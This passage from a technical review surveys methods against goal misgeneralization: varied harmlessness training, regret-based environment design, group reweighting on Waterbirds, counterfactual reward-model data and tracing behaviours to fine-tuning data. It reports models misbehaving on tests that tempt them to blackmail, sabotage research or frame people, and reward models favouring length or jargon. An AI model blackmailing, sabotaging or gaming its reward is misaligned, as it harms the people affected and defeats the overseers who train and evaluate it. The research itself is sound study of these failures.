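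These experiments measure only how often a model succeeds, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that uses it for the wrong goal. Work at Anthropic by Kutasov and colleagues comes closer to testing goals. They found that nearly all of the environments used to train Claude 4 to be harmless were conversations without tools, and concluded that this left the model poorly prepared to act as an agent. They then added descriptions of tools to the training conversations and made the developer's instructions more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for those requests. When training included these environments, the model improved faster on tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The gain was small but statistically significant.

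Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. The best version used about 30 million tokens and reduced misbehavior on the tests from 22 percent to about 3 percent, but this kind of training did not carry over well to a broader automated audit. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma worked as well on the tests and better in the audit. Training on variations too close to one known failure can therefore hide the problem without solving it, and it makes the test unreliable for detecting that problem.

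### Costs and failures

The main weakness of this method is that developers have to think of what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what the user prefers, and so keep booking them when the user wants a video call. No developer at the time would have listed "there is no pandemic" among the conditions that stayed the same throughout the training data. There are countless other such conditions, including the absence of a major war, and developers miss relevant variation even in much simpler tasks such as image classification.

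Variation also takes computing power. Training one agent on one of the 16 games took Cobbe and colleagues about 24 hours on a graphics processor. A small, older type of network learned almost nothing from such varied levels. For language-model agents, building the environments is often harder. Liu and colleagues point out that simulators are expensive and may be impossible to build for a company's private systems.

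Some situations are too dangerous to create in the real world. A robot that explores at random can damage itself or hurt someone, and nobody should give an agent in training a real opportunity to steal money. Simulation avoids the danger, but it also means that every dangerous situation in training is simulated. If the system can tell simulation from reality, "behave well in simulations" is a proxy goal, and no variation within the simulator will separate it from the intended goal.

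Even if a developer can generate any level, choosing levels at random means that much of the training takes place on levels the agent already handles well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that adapts the choice of levels to the agent's weaknesses.

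## Choosing training environments by regret

A developer who wants to train an agent on more distinguishing situations must first find them, possibly without knowing the proxy goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed automating this search. In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls and goals. A separate process chooses settings of these parameters, called levels, based on how well the agent currently does in them.

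The best-studied rule is to choose levels with high regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $m$ is the return the best policy could have earned there, minus what $\pi$ earned:

$$G(\pi; m) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; m) - V(\pi; m)$$

For a CoinRun agent that always runs right, the numbers might look like this:

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end | 9 | 9 | 0 |
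| Coin on a high ledge halfway | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Coin sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searching for high regret selects the ledge over the sealed coin, while searching for the lowest return cannot distinguish between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that in one of their maze environments, about 80 percent of the levels that a lowest-return search collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents did poorly even in ordinary levels.

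### Three search algorithms

In most environments, nobody knows the best possible return, so the search has to estimate it. PAIRED, an algorithm by Dennis and colleagues, does this with a second agent. It trains three networks together: a generator that builds levels, an antagonist, and the protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants. In each round, the generator places the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time. Both agents attempt the level several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Reinforcement learning then updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this estimate, and the protagonist to reduce it.

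When the reward favors speed, the antagonist earns more in easy levels, so the generator does best by building the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the levels get harder. After training, the protagonist solved one difficult hand-designed maze in 40 percent of attempts and another in 18 percent, while agents trained with domain randomization solved neither.

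PAIRED can also go wrong. In a car-racing game, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that its generator drifted toward simple tracks that happened to favor the antagonist, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on those. Their own algorithm, robust prioritized level replay, has no generator to train. It repeats these steps:

1. With a fixed probability, create a random level, run the agent in it without training, and estimate the regret.
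2. Otherwise, draw a level from a stored collection, favoring those with high estimated regret. Train the agent on it and update the estimate.
3. Keep the level if its estimate is among the highest so far.

An earlier version also trained on the random levels in step 1. Leaving them out halved the training data in the racing game but significantly improved driving on new tracks. Jiang and colleagues explain that training on random levels favors performance in typical levels over performance in the worst ones.

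They estimate regret in two ways, both of which use the agent's own prediction $V(s_t)$ of its future return from the state $s_t$. The first, positive value loss, measures by how much things go better than predicted. For each step $t$ of an episode, it adds up the surprises from that step on:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

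Each $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one step, and $\lambda$ controls the weight given to later surprises. The first estimate averages $A_t$ over the episode, counting negative values as zero. The second estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, averages $R_{\max} - V(s_t)$ over the episode, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has earned in that level.

Random sampling rarely produces the most useful levels when there are many parameters. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes ACCEL, which addresses this by editing stored levels. After training the agent on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits, such as adding or removing a wall. It then runs the agent in the edited level without training and keeps that level if its estimated regret is high. This relies on small edits usually causing small changes in regret.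 Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built complicated mazes, and its agents solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar test mazes, while agents trained with robust replay solved less than 80 percent.

### Two theorems about proxy goals

All three algorithms were designed to make agents more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether the algorithms would also prevent agents from learning a proxy goal.

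Their theory scales returns to between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has a return under the intended goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

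Ordinary training maximizes the average return on a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest average regret on whichever distribution is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi; \Lambda)$$

Since real training never quite reaches the optimum, both theorems allow an error of $\varepsilon$.

**Theorem 1.** If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, yet pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than $\beta C$.

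**Theorem 2.** If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its intended return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

Suppose that 1 training level in 1,000 is distinguishing ($\alpha = 0.001$), training stops within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of the optimum, every level in deployment is distinguishing ($\beta = 1$), and $C = 0.8$. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere has no loss in 999 of every 1,000 training levels and a loss of at most 1 in the remaining level, so its average loss is at most 0.001. Because this is well below 0.01, ordinary training could stop at this policy, even though it can lose more than 0.8 in deployment.

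Minimax regret training would reject this policy, because its regret is above 0.8 on a distribution containing only distinguishing levels. The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. One policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. An accepted policy has a regret of at most 0.01 on every distribution, including the deployment distribution.

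Theorem 1 shows only that ordinary training permits a proxy policy. Whether training finds one depends on inductive bias. Theorem 2 is stronger, but its condition is much harder to meet, because an average loss of 0.01 allows complete failure in 1 level in 100, whereas a worst-case regret of 0.01 allows it in none. None of the three algorithms is guaranteed to achieve such low worst-case regret.

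If the search is imperfect and only finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the possible loss in deployment grows to $\varepsilon + \eta$. In the example, a search that never finds a distinguishing level has an $\eta$ above 0.8, which makes the theorem's guarantee very weak.

### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested robust replay and ACCEL against domain randomization in three small mazes, each 13 squares by 13, with a mouse as the agent:

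| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | Cheese placed at random |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of the reverse |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the agents were tested on distinguishing levels. Domain randomization needed a share of about 10 percent to prevent goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, its agents remained competent in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in the test.

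The regret-based methods generally worked with fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with a smaller share. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, and it then succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tried. As the theory predicts, the searches usually trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have.

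Training with randomization for longer was not a good substitute for choosing levels by regret. In Cheese on a Dish, randomization eventually succeeded at a share of 0.1 percent, but at lower shares it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run, 80 minutes instead of 40 on one graphics processor, because they also have to run the agent in levels it does not train on.

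Another experiment suggests that choosing environments by regret makes the result of training depend less on inductive bias. The mouse's input in Cheese on a Dish normally contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, even randomization was fairly robust. Adding copies of the dish's position made randomization much less robust but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

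Still, when the researchers moved the cheese square by square through one maze, some agents trained with regret had blind spots, positions where they failed to fetch it.

### When the search misses the important levels

The researchers could compute exact regret only because the worlds were so small. In Keys and Chests, they checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. They also tried a more practical estimate, the highest return ever earned in a level minus the agent's current average. With this estimate, ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests and did worse than domain randomization.

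The estimate fails when the agent has never done well in a level. Suppose the best route through a level earns 2.9, but the mouse spends its time on keys and has never earned more than 1.5. If it now averages 1.4, its true regret is 1.5 (2.9 − 1.4), but the estimate is 0.1 (1.5 − 1.4). In the cheese mazes, a wandering mouse will sometimes find the cheese by accident, which shows that a higher return is possible. It is much less likely to open three scarce chests quickly by accident. ACCEL probably made the problem worse by filling its collection with edited copies of levels that the estimate had ranked too high.

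ACCEL's success also depends on which edits it can make. In the main experiments, edits could change the walls or the mouse's starting square but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could therefore only make distinguishing levels from existing ones, and it failed when training contained none ($\alpha = 0$). The researchers then allowed an edit that moved the cheese to a random square or changed whether keys or chests were scarce. With this edit, ACCEL filled its collection with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralization even at $\alpha = 0$.

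This version of ACCEL did not need to be told what the proxy was. But somebody had to make the position of the cheese a parameter that edits could change. The same limit applies to the other algorithms, and Jiang and colleagues warn that they cannot be expected to produce robust agents if the chosen parameters do not match the situations the agent will later face. A regret search relieves the developer of deciding how often each variation should appear, but not of deciding what can vary. (If no level available in training separates the two goals, regret cannot help at all.)

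The theorems also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure for cheese in a maze, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are often wrong in unusual cases. Choosing levels by regret could then do harm. If a bug rewards an agent for getting stuck in a certain kind of wall, an agent that avoids those walls has high regret on levels that contain them, and the search will keep selecting those levels until the agent learns to exploit the bug. Developers should therefore inspect the levels a search selects most often before trusting the result.

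### Better estimates of regret

Poor regret estimates are also a problem outside Keys and Chests. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) took an agent trained with the earlier, non-robust version of prioritized level replay and ran it through 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. The levels were spread evenly from ones it always failed to ones it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo tended to be slightly higher in levels the agent already solved. Positive value loss was so noisy that it was also high in many solved levels. The researchers suspect that the agent, which saw only part of its surroundings, predicted its own returns badly. Using the true regret worked well where they could compute it.

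Another proposal is to choose levels by learnability instead of regret. Learnability is defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts in which the agent solves the level. An algorithm based on this measure periodically runs the agent in thousands of random levels, stores those with the highest learnability, and mixes them with random levels in training. It outperformed domain randomization, prioritized level replay and ACCEL in four environments.

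Learnability may be a poor way to find levels that expose proxy goals, though. Suppose solving a level earns 1 and failing earns 0. A solvable level that the agent never solves has a regret of 1 but a learnability of 0, the same learnability as an impossible level. If the agent solves it once in 20 attempts, its learnability is 0.0475, while a level the agent solves nine times out of ten has a learnability of 0.09. An agent that reliably follows a proxy almost never succeeds in distinguishing levels, so learnability would rank them near the bottom. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralization.

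### When high regret is the wrong target

Searching for the environments with the highest regret can fail even when regret is calculated exactly, if the agent cannot see everything relevant. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two kinds of maze. In a T-shaped maze, the agent must turn left or right without knowing which side the goal is on. It earns 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, so its best possible average is 0 and its regret cannot fall below 1. In ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9, and regret never exceeds 0.9. The search will therefore keep choosing T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, over ordinary ones.

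This weakens Theorem 2. When some regret is unavoidable, the possible loss in deployment grows by the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the regret that is unavoidable in deployment. If the level space in the earlier example also contained these T-shaped mazes, the proxy policy's regret of a little over 0.8 would no longer stand out.

Beukman and colleagues propose an algorithm called ReMiDi, which first trains a policy on the highest-regret levels as usual. It then fixes the agent's behavior for every sequence of observations that can occur in those levels, removes them, and repeats the search on the rest. This retains the original bound on regret while allowing the agent to improve elsewhere. ReMiDi clearly outperformed standard methods in environments with a lot of unavoidable regret. However, a full run would have to cover every level, which is impractical in a large environment.

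Choosing levels by regret also changes how often the agent meets each situation. This matters only when the agent has to guess which situation it is in. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022). In one of their games, the agent must eat an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70 percent of the time and earns a reward of 3, while the banana is correct 30 percent of the time and earns 10. The banana is therefore the better choice, with an average reward of 3.0 against 2.1. But robust replay kept changing how often each fruit was correct, because this kept regret high, and its agents did worse than those trained with domain randomization.

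Their solution, SAMPLR, lets the search choose levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the current state and redraws the hidden facts with their real probabilities, given what the agent has seen so far. The agent then learns from what its action would have led to in that copy. The researchers tested this on racing tracks with invisible patches of ice, which were rare under realistic conditions. One comparison method, here called fixed frequencies, used robust replay but always drew the ice at its real frequency. Average returns were as follows:

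| Ice on the test track | Domain randomization | Robust replay | Fixed frequencies | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic amount | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40 percent of track | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60 percent of track | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR handled heavy ice best without losing performance under realistic conditions. It requires a simulator that can return to any state, and knowledge of how common the hidden conditions really are.

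Robust replay trained its agents on less ice than randomization did, although ice was the harder condition. This is probably because an agent can get more reward on a clear track, so its regret can be higher there. Similarly, a regret search may miss a level that distinguishes a proxy goal from the intended one if little reward depends on the difference, even if pursuing the proxy would matter a great deal to people.

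### Larger environments

Recent work tries to extend these methods beyond small mazes. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret estimates miss difficult levels and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They combine a new estimate, called maximised negative advantage, with a generator that receives more frequent feedback while building a level. The combination consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels in complex worlds by learnability instead of estimated regret.

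The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists PAIRED among the approaches to building training environments for language models that reason through problems. In this setting, regret is the difference between two models' returns on the same generated task.

These papers are about making systems more capable, but the evidence that regret helps with goals still comes mainly from the 13-by-13 mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable search should find rarer distinguishing situations. That seems plausible for the search, but less so for the estimate of regret. If the two models that PAIRED compares started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same tasks, they may have learned the same proxy goal. They would then fail in the same situations, so the estimated regret would be close to zero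 where the true regret is highest.

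## Correcting misleading correlations in recorded data

Choosing levels by regret requires a simulator that can build them. Many developers have only a fixed set of recordings, such as labeled photographs, hours of driving or people's choices between two answers. If a few of these recordings are distinguishing situations, the developer can give them more weight, add edited copies of existing examples, or remove the examples that teach the wrong lesson. (When the proxy and the intended goal never separate in the data, a developer needs to train several hypotheses about the goal, which is a separate method.)

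Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which sort images or text into categories and do not pursue goals. But a classifier that uses the water in the background to identify a bird has the same problem as an agent that uses the wall to find the coin.

### Giving rare examples more weight

The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset so that 95 percent of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land.

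| Group | Training images | Does the background give the right answer? | Weight that balances the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Yes | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | No | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | No | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Yes | 1.1 |

A classifier that looks only at the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95 percent. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. The weights in the last column make each group count for a quarter of the total, which lowers the classifier's score to 50 percent, no better than guessing. The developer can also discard images at random until every group has 56, but this leaves only 224 images. Balancing the two kinds of bird alone would not help, because the background would still give the right answer for 95 percent of each kind.

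Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimization) adjusts the weights during training. It minimizes the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, and $\ell$ measures the classifier's error on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The method resembles minimax regret training, but it uses four fixed groups instead of searching over levels. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. Each time it draws an example from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network with a step proportional to $q_g$. Suppose $\eta = 0.5$, all four weights start at 0.25, and the loss is 0.1 where the background matches the bird and 2 where it does not. After one update for each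 group, each mismatched group has a weight of 0.36 and each matched group has a weight of 0.14.

Group DRO, which minimizes the training loss on the worst-performing group, can fail when a large network memorizes its training images, because every group's loss is then close to zero and none stands out as worse than the others. Sagawa and colleagues found this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognize blond hair and very few of the blond people are men. Ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training images almost perfectly, and both reached only 41.1 percent accuracy on the worst group in testing. A much stronger penalty on large parameters prevented the memorization, and group DRO then reached 86.7 percent, compared with 37.8 percent for ordinary training. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

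Small groups are the easiest to memorize, so a variant of the method adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. In Waterbirds, this term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so someone must already suspect that the background is misleading, though the suspicion need not be exact. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in the CelebA group labels with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9 percent.

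### Using fewer group labels

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) automatically looks for the rare examples that break a misleading correlation. The method first trains an ordinary classifier for a short time and collects the training examples it gets wrong, then trains a new classifier on the full dataset with those examples repeated many times. The idea is that a briefly trained classifier will have learned the easy correlation and little else, so its mistakes will tend to be the rare examples.

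On Waterbirds, the mistakes included about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but slightly more than half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Leaving these out lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 percent, apparently because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set.

Another method starts from the finding that a classifier can learn the right features without relying on them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally on Waterbirds and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached 93.7 percent. The network could recognize the birds, but its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background.

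Deep feature reweighting replaces the last layer of a trained network with a new one, trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This dataset should come from data the network has not trained on, because reusing training data worked less well. Retraining takes minutes even on large image datasets, but it cannot recover information that the network has already discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that important features sometimes disappear before the last layer, and got better results by using features from all layers.

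The methods differ in the group labels they need. The validation set in the table below is data kept out of training and used to choose settings such as how long to train. The accuracies are those Kirichenko and colleagues report for Waterbirds.

| Method | Group labels in training set | Group labels in validation set | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 74.9 |
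| Just Train Twice | No | For tuning | 86.7 |
| Equal groups by discarding images | Yes | For tuning | 89.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | For tuning | 91.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | No | For tuning and the last layer | 92.9 |

Validation labels matter for Just Train Twice. When Liu and colleagues tuned the method for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent, below that of ordinary training. With labels, it did as well using a validation set of only 119 images as it did using the full set, but it lost about 10 percentage points when they halved that number.

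### What later comparisons found

Simple balancing worked nearly as well as more elaborate methods. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2021) compared seven methods on four datasets. Discarding data until the groups were equal in size gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8 percent, against 80.5 percent for group DRO, and made training about seven times faster. Most of group DRO's lead came from one dataset of sentence pairs. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy, without group labels, every method lost between 10 and 24 points.

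*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents SubpopBench, a larger comparison with 20 methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. Choosing the settings whose model had the best accuracy on its worst class (such as "waterbird") lowered scores by less than 2 points on average, and required only the ordinary labels, not group labels.

This shortcut catches the background rule on Waterbirds because the official validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water. If the validation set were as skewed as the training set, the shortcut would miss the rule, which would get 95 percent of each class right. A developer who sets aside a random part of the recordings gets a validation set with that same skew, so published results on Waterbirds are probably better than a developer should expect in practice.

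Yang and colleagues also found that, without group labels, the methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy only when the data contained a spurious correlation or too few examples of one class. When testing involved attributes that never appeared in training, they did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes worse. A developer who has not thought of the proxy and has no recordings that expose it is in this situation. Higher worst-group accuracy also tended to come with lower worst-case precision, which in medicine could mean more false alarms.

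The makeup of the rare group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of examples within the smallest group, for example by changing its species, and most existing methods lost accuracy. One that had slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original CelebA data lost about 34.7 percent. A classifier can therefore learn the intended rule for the 56 waterbirds on land in its training set and still fail on others.

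### Editing examples

If distinguishing situations are too rare to reweight, people can write new examples of them. In counterfactual augmentation, an editor changes an example just enough to change its correct label, and the developer trains on both versions. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik et al., 2020) used human editors to do this with film reviews. Suppose that most reviews of horror films in a dataset are negative. An editor might change "a dull horror film" to "a gripping horror film". In this pair, the word "horror" appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict whether a review is positive.

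This can also remove links that the classifier should learn. Suppose a review reads "a dull film, and half the audience left early", and the editor changes only "dull" to "gripping". The audience leaving early now appears with both labels, although it is good evidence of a bad film. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) found that edited data can prevent a model from learning relevant features the editors left unchanged, and can strengthen existing spurious correlations. It attributes this to a lack of variety in the edits. *CoBA* (2025) drops the rule of making the smallest edit that changes the label and tries to correct several biases at once.

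Researchers now use counterfactual augmentation on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. If people often prefer the longer of two answers because it is more complete, a reward model may learn to reward length. The preferences were correct, but a language model trained on these scores then receives a wrong reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) expresses the aim as

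$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

where $T(z)$ is the answer as it would have been with length $z$, and $r$ is its score. Two answers that differ only in length should score the same.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) labeled whether the preferred and rejected answers in a training set showed a bias such as jargon or vagueness, then created new pairs that taught the reward model not to favor it. Further training on these pairs substantially reduced all five biases tested, jargon and vagueness most of all.

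An edit that makes an answer more accurate may also make it longer or add bullet points, which recreates the correlation. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this by adding training examples that combine two answers with an unrelated question, so the correct label is a tie. Training on these examples penalizes a reward model that has learned to favor bullet points regardless of content.

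Developers should measure a bias before correcting it, because it may run in an unexpected direction. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave clearly higher scores to shorter answers on math problems. The paper's own model separates relevant from irrelevant features internally instead of editing the data, and its average score was nearly the same at every length. Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, but *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that such models often share the same errors.

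### Tracing a behavior to its training data

A developer can reweight or edit examples only after working out which correlation is at fault. This is difficult for language models because developers assemble their fine-tuning data from many datasets, each meant to teach a different behavior. *Chunky Post-Training*, by Murray, Qi and colleagues, introduces a tool called TURF for tracing the accidental patterns that such a mixture can teach. (A companion tool, SURF, searches for the failures themselves and belongs with testing.)

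TURF first prepares the training data. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. Given a prompt and a faulty response, it works as follows:

1. A language model describes the response and picks out the features most responsible for the fault.
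2. TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses most similar to each of those features.
3. It counts which clusters of prompt descriptions occur most often among the matching training examples.
4. It compares these clusters with the faulty prompt. The feature of the prompt whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

The open model Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF traced this to coding datasets. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses came from a single coding dataset.

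The researchers retrained the model to test what caused another failure. One of Tülu 3's datasets, coconot, contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of them ask when a person invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response denies that they invented it. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did. The 250 examples were consistent with both "reject false claims" and "reject claims about inventors in this form", and they made up less than 0.03 percent of the roughly 940,000 training examples.

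Murray and colleagues then trained models on different numbers of these false claims and of true claims that the model should accept. Removing false claims made the model deny true ones less often, and so did adding true claims. In every case, the model still rejected more than 90 percent of false claims. Mistaken denials fell further when the rest of coconot was also removed, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

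Adding true claims is useful in more cases than removal, because it gives the model distinguishing situations and keeps the examples of the behavior the developer wants. Removal makes sense when examples teach nothing useful. More than 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples were two-part math problems, and 93 percent of problems in that format had a response ending with the hope that the answer was correct. After the researchers deleted this phrase from the data, the model never used it.

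Later reinforcement learning does not reliably remove such patterns. One of Tülu 3's math datasets combined LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with responses that used a Python tool the deployed model did not have. Adding LaTeX to other math questions made the model try to use this tool 50 percent more often and lowered its accuracy, because it often invented wrong outputs for the tool. Reinforcement learning on math did not stop this, even though it rewarded correct answers. In other cases, later training strengthened or weakened a pattern, and the researchers could not predict which.

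TURF requires access to the full training data, which most users of a model do not have. It also finds only correlations, so a developer still has to retrain to confirm a cause. The experiments covered single exchanges, and the retraining did not include the full reinforcement learning stage, so it is unclear how well TURF would work for an agent with a proxy goal.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

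In imitation learning, a system learns a policy from recordings of an expert's actions. It can mistake an effect of those actions for their cause, a problem called causal confusion that *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) made well known. In a standard example, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and a policy trained on video of the road and dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains that the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, so the light predicts braking in the next moments without being a reason to brake.

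A driving policy that brakes only when the brake indicator light is on can look excellent on recorded data. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten stops, each 30 frames long, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The policy is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That is 20 frames, so the policy is 98 percent accurate. When the policy drives, the light starts off, so it never brakes.

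The same problem can arise without the light, because a policy that receives its own previous action as input, or can infer it from several past frames, can simply repeat that action. Giving a policy more history can therefore make it drive worse while its accuracy on recordings improves. Reweighting can partly correct this by emphasizing the ten frames in which braking begins, since they distinguish correct driving from repetition. However, someone has to notice that repetition is the proxy, and the policy can easily memorize so few frames.

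De Haan and colleagues instead search for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. Their method represents each hypothesis about these causes, or causal graph, as a list of inputs the policy may use. If the only inputs are a hazard and a brake light, the four possible lists are neither, hazard only, light only, and both. Because $n$ inputs give $2^n$ lists, the method trains a single network rather than one per list, and hides a random selection of inputs during training so that the network can act under any list.

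To choose between the hypotheses, the method can find situations in which they lead to different actions and query an expert about what to do. For example, when there is a hazard ahead and the light is off, the hazard-only policy brakes and the light-only policy does not, so one answer can decide between them. If no expert is available, the method runs the policies and favors hypotheses that earn higher returns. These trial runs are safe in a simulator, but not on a road if the car has to crash to reject a hypothesis. The method also depends on separating the input into meaningful parts, which is much harder for raw video than for a short list of instruments.

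A simpler remedy is DAgger, an older algorithm that repeatedly runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data. A car that fails to brake soon reaches many situations with a hazard ahead and the light off, and the expert's corrections break the correlation. This should be enough if the learner can observe what the expert reacts to, the expert can answer many questions, and mistakes during data collection are acceptable. It may fail if, for example, the expert brakes because of a siren and the learner has no microphone. De Haan and colleagues' method needs far fewer answers from the expert than DAgger, because the answers only have to distinguish between a limited number of hypotheses.

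### Offline learning, preferences and robots

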